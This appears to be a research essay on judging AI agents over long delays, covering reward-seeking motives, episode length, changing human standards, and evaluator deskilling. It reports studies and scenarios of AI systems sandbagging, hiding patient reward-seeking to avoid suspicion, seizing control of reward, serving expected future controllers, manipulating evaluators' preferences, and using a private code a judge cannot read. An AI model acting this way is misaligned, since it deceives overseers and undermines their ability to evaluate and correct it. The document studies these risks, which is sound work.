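Models seem less inclined to influence others when they haven't been trained on the others' reactions. In the two-player games of Roth and colleagues, a model could read its opponent's private instructions or add text to what the opponent saw. Averaged over 12 models, they read the instructions in 17.5% of series and added text in only 3.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for most of the interference. The opponents were AI models rather than people, so the result is more relevant to a panel that uses AI evaluators. The same applies to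 the Hugging Face incident, where recruiters sometimes put heavy pressure on other agents to take part in risky experiments.

### Preparing for a verdict months away

A benchmark that lasts ten hours and ends in an automated check can't show whether an agent would prepare for a verdict next year. The closest evidence is again from the Hugging Face incident. Agents that had seen an improperly obtained answer thought this had spoiled their record, so they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer. They were protecting evidence that they expected a judge to read later. But they expected to be judged at the end of the run, and the episode was over within days.

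A second difficulty is working out why an agent tries to please its evaluator. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, distinguishes two motives. A terminal reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, while an instrumental one wants it in order to achieve something else later. For example, an instrumental factory agent might behave perfectly for a year so that the panel would give it control over purchasing. The researchers think today's reward-seeking is mostly terminal, but they list measuring instrumental reward-seeking as an unsolved problem.

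Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal why it tries to please its graders, because it can write about what they want without writing why it cares. Apollo's researchers instead train a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what its graders prefer, and then see whether its behaviour changes. Their results so far don't settle whether the model pleases graders as an end in itself or to serve long-term goals. The researchers suggest also changing the model's beliefs about whether its graders have any power over those supposed goals. If it stops trying to please graders it believes lack this power, its motive was probably instrumental.

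This resembles the test of intention that Ward and colleagues used on GPT-4, and it has a similar weakness, because changing one belief can change others. Apollo's researchers taught the model Kimi K2.5 that its developers would remove some of its abilities if it scored highly on a benchmark, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. The model sometimes concluded that the developers had already removed the abilities, and did badly because it thought it was less capable.

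Patient influence would also be harder to notice than the cheating in *SWE-Marathon*. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that a model that cares only about its reward for the present task will often give itself away, because it has to act now and doesn't mind being caught afterwards. A model that wants to stay in use has a reason to avoid suspicion. If developers keep retraining models until they see no more cheating, they may select the more patient kind. Seeing no long-term preparation is therefore only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

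### Whether long episodes produce longer goals

Training could make agents more patient by giving them goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. Carlsmith thinks that training on fairly long episodes, such as a month, makes such goals "at least somewhat" more likely. His most concrete reason is that a model that has to plan for a month gets used to considering long-term consequences and becomes better at predicting them. A model would need the same habits to pursue a goal beyond the episode, so training would already have supplied part of what it needs. Carlsmith also suspects that a model trained to care about the next year would more readily extend its concern to the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes, but he admits he can't justify this.

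His main reason for doubt applies to long and short episodes alike. Training penalizes a model that gives up reward within the incentivized episode for the sake of something later, unless the model hides its goal by deliberately doing well in training. Training can't penalize a model for ignoring what happens after that episode, so a month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the next century.

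This does little to reassure the factory's owner, because the panel gives its verdict within the episode. Even an agent that cares about nothing after the term therefore has a reason to seek the panel's favor from January onwards. Carlsmith similarly argues that a model that wants only reward within a month-long episode would have an incentive to help seize control of the reward process if the attempt could increase its reward within that month. The dispute about goals beyond the episode matters mainly for what an agent might do after the term ends, or to gain a benefit that was never part of the training reward.

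Shorter episodes don't necessarily prevent long-term goals either. Developers can't wait through many year-long episodes, so they may reward short-term behaviour that they expect to lead to good results later. Carlsmith points out that this tries to make the model care about results that never affect its reward. If the attempt fails, the model may learn just to please the assessor. If it succeeds, the model has a goal beyond its episode, and the developers may have instilled the wrong one. An assessor might correctly expect a plan to make a company successful in three years but fail to see that it will also harm other people. Training would then reward a model that wants success even if it harms others as much as one that wants success without the harm, whereas a reward based on the actual results could distinguish between them.

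The same concern applies to approval in advance, since the overseer rewards actions based on where it expects them to lead. MONA removes the direct incentive to set up later rewards, but an agent that learns to share its overseer's interest in the distant future could still acquire goals about that future. Carlsmith's arguments are about what seems plausible, and none of the reward hacking experiments described so far compares the goals of models trained on episodes of different lengths.

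A model's belief about how long its episode lasts may matter as much as the episode's real length. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which need not be a single conversation or run. An agent that writes one program has little chance of gaining control of its reward before it is scored. If it regards a whole deployment as one episode, it has far more time and more actions with which to try. Continuous training on how well a deployment is going could encourage this belief, because each action would be rewarded for the success of the whole deployment.

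### Rewards that somebody assigns later

A model might also seek rewards that its developers never planned. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers models that seek high scores and might receive them long after the work. Whoever ends up controlling such models could easily reward past actions that helped them gain control. A model that expects this, and doubts that its developers will remain in charge, might start to serve the people or AI systems it expects to replace them, even if nobody has contacted it or promised it anything.

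In the factory, the agent might notice in March that the finance manager is likely to become director in the autumn and choose the next panel. It could start favouring cheap repairs because the new director might later raise its scores for the whole year. The current panel would see the agent's priorities change for no obvious reason.

Redwood Research calls this possibility plausible but "quite uncertain", and there are reasons to doubt it. Training has only rewarded models for fairly immediate results, so a model that wants reward may care little about what happens years later. A model that has learned to value the condition of the machines, rather than its score, has no reason to care if somebody edits the score. The new director would also have no need to reward the agent once it had helped. Redwood answers a related objection by arguing that such rewards would take almost no resources,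 so even a slight inclination to return favours could be enough to motivate them.

Developers may weaken the first of these doubts if they give provisional scores and keep correcting them for months, because the model then gets repeated evidence that its reward can change long after it acts. It could then learn to care about who will make the corrections. In some uses, developers could reduce the danger by deleting the records that anyone would need to train on a past run, as Redwood suggests for AI models that monitor other models. For the factory's agent, this would also destroy the evidence needed for a late verdict.

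Redwood nevertheless sees a possible use for long-term measurements, because a model that acts to get good scores will work towards whatever people can measure. One way to use them without a long wait is to score each forecast against a later one. In January the agent forecasts the chance that a pump will fail by December, and in April another forecaster, with newer information, estimates the same chance. People score January's forecast against April's, April's against July's, and so on, until they score the last against what happened to the pump. Suppose April's forecast is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If the penalty is the squared difference, the best January forecast is the average, 30%, which is also the honest forecast if April's forecaster is unbiased.

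The agent gets its score after three months instead of twelve, but it could gain by influencing the April forecaster, just as it could by influencing the panel. Redwood Research warns that incentives of this kind might make a model more responsive to long-term manipulation by outsiders, and that the damage could be greater if the model learned to game the long-term measure. It therefore suggests that such incentives should probably not make up most of a model's incentives.

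## Which judge counts when the judge changes

An evaluator's standard can change during a long delay even if no agent tries to influence it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Over up to two weeks, 404 people completed at least three sessions. They changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6–20% of the time on average, and most often when the choice was difficult.

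The factory's panel could change over the year. Suppose that in January it cares most about the condition of the machines, and by December it cares most about cost. The verdict could follow the January standard, the December standard, or some mixture of the two.

### Alice, Derek and the problem with each standard

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to overrule either the earlier Alice or the present one.

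Now suppose training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than continually encouraging her to eat well, so Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content. By her final standard the assistant has done an excellent job, but her earlier self might have been horrified.

Keeping the first standard can lead an AI to keep serving it even when the person would have had good reason to abandon it, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot might learn what Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourage those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them. If he changes anyway, the best policy under the old standard may be to change him back. Asking him every few months what he wants might not help, because by then he may want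 the chatbot to keep encouraging those patterns.

A fixed standard can also give an AI a reason to change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate every step of it at −10. An assistant that follows his initial standard would still push him into poetry and keep him there.

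Under Derek's final standard, the assistant's best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop. Derek is then ambitious again when he judges the whole period, and he approves of all the poetry. An agent that can time its influence can therefore choose which version of the evaluator judges it. The factory's agent might spend the year on expensive overhauls, then make the panel anxious about breakdowns just before the vote.

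Averaging the standards doesn't solve the problem. In the conspiracy example, the original Bob rates each exposure at −100 and the converted Bob rates it at +100. If the later standard has a weight of w and doing nothing scores 0, an exposure scores

100w − 100(1 − w) = 200w − 100,

so converting Bob pays once w is above one half. If the converted Bob were more enthusiastic and gave +1,000, any weight above about 9% would be enough. An average also requires that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which Carroll and colleagues point out is a disputed assumption.

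### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which standard an AI should serve. The table shows what the best policy under each rule would do in three of their examples. In the third, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but after exercising she wants the trainer to keep nudging her.

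| Notion of alignment | Standard that counts | Converts Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? | Nudges Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at each moment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Final reward | The standard at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The standard at the start | No | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts reward | The standard the person would have had at each moment without the AI | No | Yes | No |
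| Constrained real-time reward | The standard at each moment, but the AI must not alter how it develops | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The present standard, ignoring all later steps | No | Yes | No |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every standard the person could come to hold | No | No | No |

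Several of these objectives resemble ways the factory could be judged. If the panel votes in December by the views it holds then, that is final reward. Scoring with a scorecard fixed in January is initial reward. Asking what the panel would have thought if the agent had followed a default policy is close to natural shifts reward.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto "unambiguous desirability". It accepts a plan only if the plan rates at least as highly as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to hold. It then picks an acceptable plan that no other plan beats by one standard without doing worse by another.

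Suppose the factory's default is to follow the manufacturers' service schedules, which scores 5 by both January's standard and December's. A thorough overhaul scores 9 by January's standard and 4 by December's, while a cheap plan scores 3 by January's and 9 by December's. ParetoUD rejects both alternatives because each scores below the default by one standard, even though each has a higher total. It would accept a plan that scored 6 by both standards, but the more the standards disagree, the less likely such a plan is to exist.

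Under the other cautious rule, constrained real-time reward, the AI also does nothing in all three examples. Every other rule can lead to influence that the person has good reason to object to, though privileged reward avoids this only if the designers choose well. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a lot of inaction or make difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable.

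Every rule that doesn't leave the choice to the designers gives the same answer for Bob and Diana, because the two examples are mathematically identical. In both, an action that the person dislikes turns them into someone who wants more of it. Many people would object to converting Bob but approve of nudging Diana, although Carroll and colleagues note that the nudge could be paternalistic. To treat the two cases differently, a general rule would need information about what kind of change took place, in addition to the ratings and how they change.

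Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. People have no complete theory of how to help someone whose preferences change, but they usually help each other in acceptable ways, and an AI might learn to do the same.

### Which changes should count

One way to separate the cases is to ask whether the person has learned something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes between changes that come from learning or reasoning and genuine changes of value, which leave a person no better informed. If the factory's panel stops worrying about an alarm because inspections showed it to be harmless, its later standard deserves more weight. If the panel has only come to care more about cost, the later standard has no such advantage. The paper acknowledges that avoiding unwanted changes of value would still require distinguishing legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

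The kidney study shows how hard it is to tell from behaviour alone whether someone's earlier or later answers should count. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would favour their later answers, or they may have become tired and taken shortcuts, which would favour the earlier ones. The recorded choices fit both explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also collecting people's reasons.

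Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable, so they would limit it rather than forbid it. In their proposal, an AI tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to constraints on how it changes the person. Two of the constraints are:

- **Coherence:** the AI must not cause too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. If D measures the conflict at each step, the discounted total Σ γᵗDₜ must stay below a set limit.
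- **Endorsement:** the person at the end must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.

Alice's assistant could satisfy both. Once it has soothed her worries, her wish for fast food no longer conflicts with her wish to be healthy, and she is satisfied at the end. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far an AI may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, which might protect Alice. But such a limit could also restrict a good teacher, and somebody has to decide how large a change is too large. Kanwal and Tran present their model as a starting point, not a finished method.

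Their model does draw one useful distinction, between what the AI does and how people have arranged the interaction. The factory's agent chooses the wording of its letters, but the owner decides whether the panel receives a letter every month. The owner can therefore reduce the agent's influence without first deciding which changes of opinion are legitimate.

### When evaluators lose their skill

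A later evaluator usually has more evidence but may be worse at interpreting it. People who hand work over to AI may lose the skill they need to judge that work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help detect adenomas. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

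The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain it.

The study doesn't establish that AI caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Margaret Zhou adds that the two groups of patients probably still differed in ways the adjustment missed, and that the study lacked data on how long the endoscopists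 took to withdraw the instrument, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Another reason for caution is that endoscopists using the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it in the first period. That difference could be chance, but the heavier workload or a different mix of patients may have lowered detection in the second period both with and without the AI.

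*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and described that evidence as an early signal. A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

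| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the confidence interval for the experienced group allows a fall to about 23%. The AI hadn't helped that group, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that they tested endoscopists after the AI was gone, while those in the Polish study were still using it on other days. So any loss of skill may be temporary.

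Both studies are about spotting growths on a screen, and the endoscopists kept doing colonoscopies throughout. An engineer who spends a year reading an agent's reports may get much less practice at inspecting machines, so the loss of skill could be larger or last longer. The owner could check by asking the panel to assess a few machines with known wear in January and again before the vote.

### Frozen and updated AI judges

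An AI judge that nobody retrains may stop representing the people whose standard it learned, even though it can still inspect a pump as well as before. Keswani and colleagues trained small models on each participant's choices from one session and tested them on later sessions. For the participants whose answers and decision patterns were least stable, the models' errors increased over time in three of four tests. The increases were smaller for everyone else. If the changes in people's choices were noise, a newer model wouldn't necessarily be a better guide to what they value.

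A frozen judge can also fall behind the agent, as happened in MONA's loan experiment once the agent had developed its private code. A judge that can't read such a code may miss what a report conveys to the agent's later steps or to other copies of the agent. The tone of the summaries could also still sway the model in that experiment, even though it was frozen.

In the same experiment, the ordinary RL agent read its own summaries and learned to rely on the code because doing so raised its score. This suggests that an updated judge could go wrong in a similar way, although the reader in the experiment was part of the agent and not an independent judge. For example, a factory judge retrained on the agent's reports and the panel's past scores might learn that a reassuring tone predicts a high score, and start to reward the tone.

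This evidence is only indirect, and there seems to be no direct test of a judge that developers repeatedly update on the work of the agents it judges. A developer could keep the old and updated versions of the judge and compare them on machines where engineers have measured the wear and the agent never touched the records. If the updated judge is more accurate on these machines, it has probably learned something about maintenance. If it is no more accurate but gives the agent's own reports higher scores, the developer has reason to suspect that it has learned to favor the agent's way of presenting its work. Old test cases would be less useful for judging a maintenance method nobody has tried.

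### What to fix early

The owner can use different dates for different parts of the evaluation. How much machine condition matters compared with cost can be fixed in January, because that is a question of value and December's panel has no better claim to answer it than January's. The owner can then measure the wear itself in December, since it is a question of fact and the evidence is usually better by then. The January panel could also record how it would score a set of hypothetical results, so that the December panel can see when its own judgment has changed.

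Some discoveries should still change the standard. If corrosion is ruining machines and the scorecard omits it, keeping the scorecard would be a form of lock-in. The owner could allow a change only when the evidence convinces engineers who have had no contact with the agent. This tests whether the reason for the change is convincing without the agent's letters, though the agent may still have shaped the evidence.

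Whether this review is worthwhile depends on how persuasive the agent is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the standard ought to change during the year, and ignoring this would cost 2 points. There is also a 10% chance that the agent talks the panel into a bad change, which would cost 8. The expected loss is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 from keeping January's standard and 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 from trusting December's. If the outside engineers accept two-thirds of the good changes and a quarter of the bad ones, the expected loss is

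0.3 × ⅓ × 2 + 0.1 × ¼ × 8 = 0.4,

which is lower than either. With a more persuasive agent that has a 30% chance of talking the panel into a bad change, the loss rises to 2.4 from trusting December's panel and to 0.8 with the outside review. Keeping January's standard still costs 0.6, so it becomes the best choice despite the risk of lock-in.
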